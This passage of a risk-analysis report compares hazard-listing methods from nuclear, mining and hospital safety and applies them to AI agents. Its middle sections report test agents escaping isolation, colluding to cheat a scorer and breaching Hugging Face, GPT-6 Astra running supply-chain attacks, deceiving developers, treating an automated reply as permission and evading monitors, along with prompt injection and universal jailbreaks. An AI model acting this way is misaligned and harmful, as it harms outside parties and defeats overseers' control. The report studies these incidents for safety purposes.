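Limiting a system to a defined use also changes who can list its initiating events. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that the companies that build applications have to do the hazard analysis, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where its customers will use it. The company with the payment agent can list the documents that reach the agent and the records it can change. The model's developer cannot do this for every customer, which is one reason developers select broad threats such as biological weapons instead.

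### What the workshop found

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed case against lists. It draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues argue that traditional probabilistic risk assessment depends on analysts being able to specify most failure modes in advance, and that they cannot do this for a general-purpose AI system because it works in open-ended surroundings and can acquire new abilities quickly.

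They found no objective criterion for a sufficient set of scenarios. Analysts have to choose a few scenarios from a very large range, and nobody can say what share of the risk those scenarios cover. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. Chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent catalogue, and there are few past cases of loss of control to learn from.

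The workshop discussion therefore suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. Missing scenarios do lower the total, but it can still be too high if analysts overestimate the harm from the scenarios they list. Suppose they estimate that harm at $100 million a year when it is really $60 million, and the scenarios they missed cause another $20 million. The true total is $80 million, which is below their "lower bound". SaferAI's cyber models could overestimate harm in this way because they assume that defenders do not respond.

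How much missing scenarios matter depends on what the assessment is for. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound on risk may be good enough for comparing two safeguards or finding the most important paths to harm. It is much less suitable for showing that a model's risk is below an acceptable level, because the missing scenarios could raise the total above that level. Anthropic's claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient" is a claim of this second kind, so it needs better evidence of coverage than a decision about what to fix first.

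The paper also describes most risk models as snapshots. They follow a likely attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack and change their practices from month to month. Analysts could model these responses, but would then have to estimate many more uncertain numbers. They could instead update a simple model often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

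This is the judgement of a small group, and nobody at the workshop measured what share of the risk existing lists omit. But Murray and Wisakanto, who helped write the paper, each led work on one of the methods it criticises, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own models.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it may be hard to choose a set of worst cases that adequately covers AI applications. Engineers often deal with an endless variety of events by choosing a worst case that covers the rest, such as the largest credible tsunami. If a sea wall can withstand that wave, nobody has to list the smaller ones. This method relies on ranking waves by size, but instructions to an AI agent have no such scale, and one that looks harmless may do more damage than one that looks dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the view that serious failures increasingly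 come from many normal variations coinciding, which leaves an analyst with no single event to list.

Gaps in existing lists may also reflect a lack of effort. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. If few organisations have tried, these gaps are only weak evidence that a better list is impossible.

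### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a partial test of both views, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and outside researchers examined the agents' reasoning. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

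OpenAI's chronology begins two months earlier, with events in training. The table breaks the main episodes into the parts of a failure mode. The initiating event for July comes from the outside researchers.

| Date | Initiating event | Mechanism | Progression | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | A training task depends on online documents that the agent cannot reach | The agent looks for an unauthorised way to finish the task | It tries to reach the internet through an internal software service and fails | None described |
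| 12–13 May | Training tasks depend on a data file that the agents do not have | The same | Agents start leaving each other requests, and one uses a stranger's exposed access token to search Hugging Face | Unauthorised use of an outside account |
| 26 June – 5 July | Not stated; the agents are taking ExploitGym | Agents take control of the internal service | Staff investigate an alert but let the test continue | The service breaks down, and OpenAI takes it offline |
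| 8–13 July | An agent decides that it cannot solve its task legitimately | Agents cooperate to cheat | They get out of the test environment, share what they find and attack Hugging Face | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and copy four private code repositories |

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave the agent an impossible task. The spreadsheet the agent had to complete referred to documents on the internet, which it was not allowed to use. A person would probably have reported the problem, but the agent kept trying for a long time.

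The outside researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they learned from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. On 8 July, the agent that had given up on solving its task by legitimate means opened a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents, all in separate environments, used it to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

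The agents' most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt also lists the reason that Fortune (2026) reported in July, which was to find the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they went on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would notice and fail them. A list of initiating events would not have included this mistaken belief. STPA might have brought an analyst closer to anticipating it, since it prompts questions about what a controller believes.

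Some agents also ended their own runs to get information for the others. A threat model in which each agent tries to maximise its own score would not predict this, even if it included the event that started the cheating.

OpenAI's chronology does not include what first led the agents to take over the internal service in June. METR and Redwood looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The account of those points comes from OpenAI, whose safeguards failed.

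### What earlier documents had described

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on an earlier model, described the start of this failure nearly two years before. In a hacking test, the target computer failed to start, so the model could not complete the task as intended. The model found that part of the test's infrastructure had been left open to it by mistake, and used this to get the answer. The initiating event was the task becoming impossible, and the mechanism was the agent's search for other means. OpenAI judged the behaviour harmless in that case but noted that it resembled the way a more dangerous system might gather resources.

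According to OpenAI's incident report, its network controls were also meant to address the risk of the next step, unauthorised connections from the test environment to the outside. The company wrote this account after the incident, but it is plausible, because isolating the agents would otherwise have had little purpose.

Other documents covered only parts of the rest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentioned collusion between models but did not describe a chain of events, SaferAI's cyber scenarios did not include an AI agent as the attacker, and Barrett and colleagues' STPA left out interactions among several agents. None of these documents described hundreds of agents in separate environments organising themselves and attacking another company to do better in a test.

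The initiating event was therefore easier to foresee than the progression, as at Three Mile Island. This partly supports the first side, because a short list of initiating events for AI agents could reasonably have included "the agent cannot complete its task by permitted means".

It is easy to overrate this success in hindsight. Agents often fail to complete tasks, usually without any harm, so OpenAI could not have judged from the entry alone how much to worry. It would also have needed the probability that an agent responds to an impossible task by breaking out, which a list of initiating events does not provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs a million tasks a month and 1 in 100 is impossible, so the initiating event happens 10,000 times a month. The company can expect one breakout in about eight years if 1 agent in a million responds by breaking out, but one every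 month if 1 in 10,000 does.

### Agents that adapt, and signs that build up

That probability likely rose between May and July. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new message board in July had been trained while an earlier board existed. They could have learned to use a board during that training, although OpenAI's chronology does not establish how much it contributed. The change had no clear beginning, so it fits the second side's description of a gradual failure, and an analysis written in April would have described agents with different habits.

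The agents also adapted to new defences. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, removed the login details that agents had shared, and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different way to leave messages. If OpenAI had listed each route as a separate initiating event, the list would have been out of date within two days. A broader entry, such as "isolated agents communicate with each other", would still have applied.

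An operating domain would have helped less here than it does with a car because these agents, unlike a car, worked to extend the limits of their environment. OpenAI had restricted the use quite tightly, to one kind of test in an isolated environment. By OpenAI's account, the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The system was therefore outside its domain for eleven days without the company noticing, which is the weakness that Bloomfield and Rushby warn about.

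Still, some warning signs were visible before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and investigating staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need to stop. A second alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the messages' significance at the time.

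If someone had already recorded as a failure mode that messages between isolated agents could lead to a coordinated escape, the engineer on call on 27 June would have had a reason to stop the test. Whether this would have helped is speculation, because people also ignore written warnings. But the possibility supports recording gradual changes as conditions to watch, as a team could do after an STPA.

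### Whether the same few events recur

In three of the four rows of the table, an agent could not complete its task by permitted means, or believed it could not. The rows are not independent evidence of a pattern, because they come from one company and involve the same internal service. The main model in July was what METR and Redwood call the "highly-persistent internal model", and a less persistent model might have given up.

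Reports about other companies make it less likely that the pattern is limited to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat. METR has also documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. These incidents share a motive and a mechanism, but the description is too brief to show whether each began with an impossible task.

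Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The initiating event was a mistake in setting up the tests, and the agent need not have found its task impossible. A review that listed only impossible tasks would have missed it. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described further incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

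So at least two initiating events belong on any list for AI agents under test: a task that the agent cannot complete by permitted means, and a test environment with the wrong boundaries. A team could have listed both before 2026. But the sample is biased towards failures in testing, where developers keep detailed records and can read the agents' reasoning. Failures in customers' systems, or attacks by criminals running a model on their own computers, may start in other ways and leave less evidence.

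With better records, analysts could judge how good such a list is. METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the apparent motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. Nuclear analysts similarly used operating records to extend the Reactor Safety Study's list.

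Analysts could test a list by counting the new incidents that do not fit it. If 30 incidents in a row all fit, and they are a random sample of independent cases, analysts can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 10 incidents fall outside the list. With 300 incidents, the figure drops to about 1 in 100. Real incidents would not meet these conditions well, since companies share methods and agents copy each other. A new model might also behave differently enough to make the old count irrelevant. The few incidents that do not fit could also cause most of the harm.

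The test is also easy to pass with vague categories. Every incident in the table fits "the agent misbehaves", but that entry would not help anyone prevent the next one. The nuclear rule for grouping events is a better standard. Under that rule, events belong together only if they require much the same response. An agent with an impossible task needs an acceptable way to report the problem and a scoring system that does not punish it for reporting. To avoid running a test with the wrong boundaries, somebody needs to check the connections before the run begins. These responses differ, so the two events belong in separate groups, even if both end with an agent on the public internet.

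Nuclear lists also have a final category for anything else that shuts the reactor down. An AI list needs one too, with safeguards that work whatever the cause. For example, OpenAI's rule of pausing an activity after a likely breach of a critical boundary applies whether the breach came from an impossible task, a configuration mistake or something nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that preparing for unlisted events can make a system more expensive and less well suited to the listed ones. A company that pauses its tests at every ambiguous sign will lose time to false alarms, and its staff may come to see the rule as a nuisance.

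## Whether safeguards should count when a failure is judged credible

A safeguard can make a failure so unlikely that a review team wants to drop it from its list of credible failures. Suppose a team rules out a mudflow because the tailings behind a dam are too dry to flow. They might be dry because the climate is dry and the material drains by itself, or because a pump runs day and night. The team's measurements might look the same in both cases, but in the second the team is relying on the pump, and a mudflow could become possible some months after the pump stops.

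Neither of the two tests that Small and colleagues report settles whether the pump should count. A team judging whether a failure is physically possible must still decide whether to assume the dam's pump is running, and a team judging whether the failure is negligibly rare must decide whether the pump can be the reason it is rare. The global tailings standard doesn't settle this either, because the water controls in its definition can depend on equipment and maintenance.

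### Conditions for relying on a safeguard

Willis and colleagues, the engineers from BHP and Rio Tinto, observe that people often judge credibility on assumptions about outside conditions, the behaviour of the facility and the effectiveness of its controls, and don't always state them. They examine the approaches in common use, allowing for controls that are missing, inadequate or broken, and look for places where relying on a control could misstate the risk and give false assurance. They advise anyone who declares a failure mode non-credible to understand what they are assuming about controls. For the pump, this would include how long the tailings stay dry after it stops and who would notice.

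The rule for US fuel-cycle plants is stricter. Under NUREG-1520, an applicant may not call an event "not credible" because of a plant feature that could credibly fail. Events with that label don't require safeguards, so an applicant who used a safeguard to justify the label would no longer have to keep the safeguard. Under this rule, the mudflow stays on the list if the tailings are dry because of the pump. If the site itself keeps them dry, the team could argue that the physical properties of the material make a mudflow not credible.

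The NRC does count safeguards at the next step, when the applicant estimates how likely a listed accident is. The accident stays in the analysis however good the safeguards are, and the applicant has to describe what each safeguard does and which of its features matter. In one of the NRC's examples, a hopper must not leak nuclear material. The description has to include the double gasket at the outlet, but not the hopper's size or what it is made of. The applicant also has to state any starting conditions assumed in the estimate.

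The NRC says that an applicant without high-quality management at its plant should not assume that any safeguard fails less often than about 1 time in 10. The limit applies even to passive devices, which have no moving parts and need no operator. A tank whose shape prevents a chain reaction may be extremely reliable while it is in place, but a maintenance team with poor records could replace it with a tank of the wrong shape.

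The *Brunswick West Tailings Storage Facility Credible Failure Mode Assessment* documents how each failure would progress and which controls would act on it before ruling out the non-credible failure modes and estimating the likelihood of the rest. Readers can therefore see which controls existed when the assessors ruled out a failure mode, but the list alone does not show which controls the decision depended on.

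### The case for counting safeguards

A review that counts safeguards describes the facility as people run it. If a team ignored the safeguards, a dam with two well-kept spillways would have the same list of credible failure modes as a dam with none, and an owner who paid for another spillway would see no change in that list. Emergency planners would also have to prepare for floods that the spillways could easily handle, leaving them less time for more likely ones.

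"Without safeguards" is also hard to define. A tailings dam's embankment holds back the tailings, so a team that excluded everything protective would have no dam to assess. Each team therefore has to decide which features belong to the system and which are safeguards added to it, and two teams may decide differently. The same problem arises with an AI model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. The training is a safeguard, but nobody can switch it off like a filter, because it has changed the model itself.

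The NRC's rule avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether a feature could credibly fail, not on whether the feature is a safeguard. Under this rule, a pump could credibly fail but a thick concrete wall might not. Someone must still judge whether the wall could credibly fail, but engineers can support that judgement with evidence about concrete.

### What happens to a safeguard after a failure leaves the list

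The main argument against counting safeguards at the screening stage is that dropping a failure can weaken the safeguard that justified dropping it. In Blackett's model wording, a rejected failure mode also leaves the monitoring programme. If nobody is looking for the failure, a broken safeguard may stay broken for longer, and the NRC's arithmetic shows how much this matters. For two events that have to overlap, the yearly frequency is

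frequency of the first × how long it lasts × frequency of the second

Suppose that debris blocks a spillway about once in 10 years, and that a storm large enough to need the spillway also comes about once in 10 years. If an inspector visits every week and has the debris cleared, the blockage lasts a week at most:

0.1 × 1/52 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002 a year, or about once in 5,000 years

With a limit of once in 1,000 years, the team drops the failure. The mine then cuts the weekly inspection, because no failure on the list requires it, and the next blockage lasts a year:

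0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years

The team's estimate was right when they made it, but it depended on the inspection, which their own decision helped end.

Mining companies and aviation regulators try to prevent this by naming critical controls, the safeguards that matter most for a particular accident. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, advises organisations in *Evaluating controls using function type and criticality* to use the label to decide which controls to check and monitor first. It adds that the other controls still matter, since several of them failing together can have an effect equivalent to the failure of a critical one. *Preventing unwanted events critical controls* (2024), a paper on how mining companies apply the idea, describes the approach's premise as finding weak controls before an incident rather than in the investigation afterwards. This works only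 if the accident is still in the records, because a control can only be identified as critical in relation to a particular accident.

Reviewers can also overrate a safeguard that is working as designed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and got past the protections about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

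The NRC's order of work gives each side most of what it wants. Analysts list failures without regard to safeguards, then take safeguards into account when they estimate likelihood and decide what to do next. The drawback is a longer list, including some failures that require nothing beyond maintaining existing safeguards.

### Two checks on one invoice

Whether a failure of the invoice-paying agent is judged credible can depend on whether its two safeguards fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent receives 10 malicious invoices a year and obeys the hidden instruction in 5 per cent of them. Two checks follow, and each misses 1 fraudulent payment in 10. The company drops any failure that it expects less often than 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years.

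| Assumption | Wrongful payments a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | Keep |
| Two independent checks | 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 | Drop |
| The second check always fails with the first | 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Keep |

The second and third rows describe the same two checks with the same individual miss rates. They differ by a factor of 10 because in the third row the second check catches nothing that the first misses. This could happen if both checks compare the invoice with the supplier register, since the agent may already have put the attacker's account number in the register.

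Most real pairs of safeguards are somewhere between these extremes. If *x* is the chance that the second check misses a payment that the first has already missed, the result is

10 × 0.05 × 0.1 × *x* = 0.05*x*

This is below 0.01 only if *x* is below 0.2. With fully independent checks *x* is 0.1, so the company's decision changes if the second check is merely twice as likely to miss the payments that got past the first. It doesn't take much to double it. Suppose that one in nine of the first check's misses has a cause that also defeats the second check, while the rest are independent. Then

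*x* = 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/10 = 0.2

and the failure is exactly at the limit.

To find out whether the checks tend to miss the same payments, the company would have to test them in sequence, because separate tests would show each missing 1 in 10 either way. If it sent 500 fraudulent payments through both, about 50 would get past the first check. The second would miss about 5 of those 50 if the checks were independent, about 10 at the company's limit, and all 50 if they always failed together. Fifty payments is a small sample for distinguishing 5 misses from 10, but it would reveal a second check that catches nothing the first one missed.

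This is why NRC guidance bases the likelihood of an accident on how the safeguards are related as well as on each one's failure rate, and asks applicants to point to identifiable features of the design. A second program that uses the same register would not be a good second check on the invoice, but a phone call to the supplier at the number in the original contract would be, because it uses nothing that the agent can change.

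The 5 per cent in the example also depends on a safeguard, the model's training to ignore instructions hidden in documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's automated tests, resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with its new model. If the company put Astra in charge of its invoices and used the remaining 0.21 per cent, the third row would become

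10 × 0.0021 × 0.1 = 0.0021 a year

and the team would drop the failure even though the second check is useless. That decision would be fragile. Fifty malicious invoices a year would bring the figure back above the limit, and forging invoices costs criminals little. The NRC tells applicants to estimate conservatively how often a safeguard will have to act and, if that rate could credibly change, to control it. The company cannot control how many invoices criminals send. It can control which model reads them, but somebody who later switches to a cheaper model needs to know that the exclusion depended on Astra.

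A company could avoid much of this by recording how often it expects each failure without the checks and with them, which here would be 0.5 and 0.005 times a year. The first figure is the rate to expect if the checks stop working. Comparing the two shows managers that they are relying on two pieces of software to make the failure 100 times less frequent.

### Testing AI models without their safeguards

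AI developers already separate the two steps to some extent. They test what a model can do, often with protections removed, and then rely on protections when they decide whether to release it. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because of what the model can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then argued that stronger protections made release acceptable. Those protections did not lower the rating, so the threat stays on OpenAI's list, much as an accident stays on a fuel-cycle plant's list.

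The system card also separates some of the layers of protection. OpenAI tested whether attackers could persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It ran this test without the protections used in the released product. OpenAI notes that the test measures only one layer and that the product adds others, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous activity. It says its safeguards for a model at this level have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

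In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions before its public release. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra went outside the limits of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs and completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will use. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI reworded the task to confine it explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

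The result does not mean that the released product would attack somebody in 29.2 per cent of similar tasks. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The rate for the product would be roughly

29.2% × P(the safeguards miss the attack, given that the model attempts one)

If the safeguards missed 1 attack in 100, the combined probability would be about 0.3 per cent, and if they missed 1 in 10, about 3 per cent. AISI's test did not measure how often the safeguards miss attacks. Its estimate of how often the model attempts them is also uncertain, because the model may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of the result and concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

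That is enough to keep the failure on a list, and the test could also detect a change that a test of the finished product would probably miss. Suppose again that the safeguards miss 1 attack in 100, and that testers run each model 100 times with the safeguards on. They should expect 0.06 successful attacks from Sol and 0.3 from Astra, so they would most likely see none from either and report no difference. With the classifiers off, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. If the safeguards are no better at catching Astra, the remaining risk has grown by the same factor.

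OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. In its simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a security test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, compares the two sets of results and concludes that OpenAI's figures do not establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment. A reviewer therefore needs the figure for the situation under review. A company that uses Astra to test its own network by attacking it, for example, should give more weight to AISI's.

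Many companies rely on a safeguard in which the agent asks a person before it does something risky. In the AISI test, Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A review that counted "the agent asks first" as a safeguard would have been right that the agent asks, but no person was there to refuse.

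Tests can leave out the defenders' safeguards as well as the developer's. In December 2026, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of part of a well-protected simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. But the models' safeguards were off, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

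The network also lacked a barrier that its builders had counted on. They meant the models to break into outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach those services directly. An assessment of Zero Energy based on its design would have included that barrier.

Removing safeguards for a test creates a risk. AISI reported that agents in one of its evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI has said of such incidents that the test configurations had reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary deployment. This is a fair point about the product, but a review of the testing has to assume that those safeguards are absent.

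### When AI safeguards fail together

The release decision depends on the same quantity as the invoice example, the chance that one safeguard fails given that another already has. OpenAI says its main protection against harmful actions by the model is training it to behave as intended, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. The monitoring includes reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If the training fails in a way that leads the model to try to hide what it is doing, the model may also keep the evidence out of its written reasoning. Monitoring would then be most likely to fail when the training has already failed, which is when OpenAI needs it.

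OpenAI's results suggest that this dependence is real, though they do not measure its size. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Both points concern how often the first safeguard fails, not how reliable the monitor is after that failure, so the monitor's miss rate in ordinary runs is the wrong figure to use when multiplying the two failure rates. Tests of monitors can mislead in other ways too, and in November 2026 AISI published a case study of how one component of such a test can undermine claims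 that a monitor is reliable.

Safeguards against malicious users can also fail together, because a single universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, can defeat them for many requests and many users. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. The extra hours make the first success harder, but they do not make each later request 40 times less likely to succeed. Once somebody had published the method, a reviewer who treated a thousand attempts as independent tests of the safeguard would greatly underestimate how many would succeed.

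## How often review teams disagree and what they miss

A team's list of credible failure modes depends partly on who is on the team, so a failure may get an emergency plan or be dropped for reasons that have little to do with the system. Two teams can also agree and both be wrong, so it helps to compare their lists with later events as well as with each other.

### Seven teams at one ammonia store

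Between 1998 and 2001, seven organisations analysed the same plant in a European project called ASSURANCE. They included the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the French institute INERIS and the Dutch research organisation TNO. The plant supplies a fertiliser factory with ammonia, which is toxic. The ammonia arrives by ship, truck and pipeline, and the plant can store 15,000 tonnes in a refrigerated tank and 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. The teams had the same documents, could join the same site visit and received the same answers to their questions.

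The seven teams searched for accidents in different ways. Some worked back from a release of ammonia to its causes, some worked forward from faulty parts, and others used checklists of possible releases. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail but that all seven teams identified the most important events. It gives no percentage for the overlap.

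This is good evidence that competent teams can agree on the main accidents at a plant of this kind. But an ammonia store has a limited number of tanks, pipes and connections that could release a dangerous cloud, so agreement is easier there than for a dam on poorly understood ground. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against extending the result to accident prevention, because the search methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and ways to prevent them.

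The teams also used the same words for different accidents. For some, "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed a hole in 40 per cent of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues gave the definition of the scenario the highest score when they rated the sources of uncertainty in the calculated risks. This supports the Bureau of Reclamation's insistence on full descriptions, since two teams could both list "tank rupture" and plan for different emergencies.

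### How far the frequencies differed

Six of the teams estimated yearly frequencies for a common set of 11 accidents. The largest disagreement was about the jointed arm that connects a truck to the store. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years, a 25,000-fold difference.

Some of the disagreement had simple causes. For one pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. They also used different failure records and sometimes took different figures from the same record. The project's coordinators therefore had them recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries.

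| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all 11 accidents, the median spread fell from a factor of about 150 to 44. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, the remaining differences were basically one or two orders of magnitude except for the truck's unloading arm, but their figures also show differences of more than a factor of 100 for the ship's unloading arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate by a factor of about 600.

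The high estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves while connected, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. The team had failure records only for the first cause, and its guesses for the other three made up most of the total. The estimate could still be right, because a driver could well pull away too early, and a team that used only records of mechanical breaks would leave that out.

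Differences of this size matter if a team drops failures below a fixed frequency. With a limit of 1 in a million a year, the six teams would have disagreed about nine of the 11 accidents, even with common assumptions. All of them would have kept the accident at the ship's unloading arm. Every team that estimated the frequency of a rupture of the refrigerated tank would have dropped it, although that tank holds most of the ammonia. The teams did not actually screen this way, and kept very unlikely scenarios if the consequences were in the worst category.

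The teams agreed more closely on how to rank the accidents. In their first estimates, all six ranked a burst truck tank last, and four ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm first. But this agreement was fragile too, because only four of the six still ranked the burst truck tank last after recalculating.

The seventh team ranked the accidents in almost the reverse order. It counted how many independent faults each accident would require instead of estimating frequencies. The accident with the truck's tank required only one or two faults, so the team ranked it among the most likely, while the accident with the ship's arm required more than three and ranked among the least likely. A count like this gives the same weight to a fault that happens every month as to one that happens once in a century.

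The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. One team calculated that if a pressurised tank burst in calm weather, the ammonia could kill 1 per cent of the people exposed to it as far as 570 metres away, while another team put that distance at 3,800 metres. Emergency planners who relied on the first team would leave out everyone living between those distances. They may not be able to tell from a team's own uncertainty range how much another team's estimate would differ, because in an earlier European exercise individual teams' ranges were much narrower than the differences between teams.

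### Two hospital teams and the same two antibiotics

In 2009, teams at two hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust applied failure mode and effects analysis to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams included several professions, and they divided the process into much the same main steps, but they agreed much less about which failures to list. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Together they found 83 different failures.

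The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. If they searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about

50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

which would leave 64 failures on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the share of marked animals they catch a second time. The assumptions are doubtful here. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, so the true total could be higher. But if the teams described the same failure in different words, the real overlap was larger and the total could be lower.

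Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of the 22 reports that fitted the scope of the analysis, 13 described types of failure that the teams had identified. Neither team had listed the failures in the other nine. Seven of these were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drug to be swallowed instead of injected.

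Hospital reports cover only a small share of what goes wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, a reporting system picked up about 6 per cent of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. The share of real failures that the teams listed could therefore be well above or below 13 in 22. But under-reporting can't explain why two groups of hospital staff left missed doses off their lists.

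It may partly explain another difference. The teams expected most of the failures they identified to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores. The teams may have exaggerated, or they may have known about failures that nobody reported.

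The teams also ranked their failures differently. In this method, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. A failure that scores 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If another team rates each failure one point more severe, the first rises to 256 and the second only to 216. A small disagreement about one score can therefore change which failure the hospital deals with first. Shebl and colleagues also object that multiplying the scores has no sound mathematical basis, because the scales only rank failures and a severity score of 8 does not mean twice as severe as a 4.

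### Gaps that people do not notice

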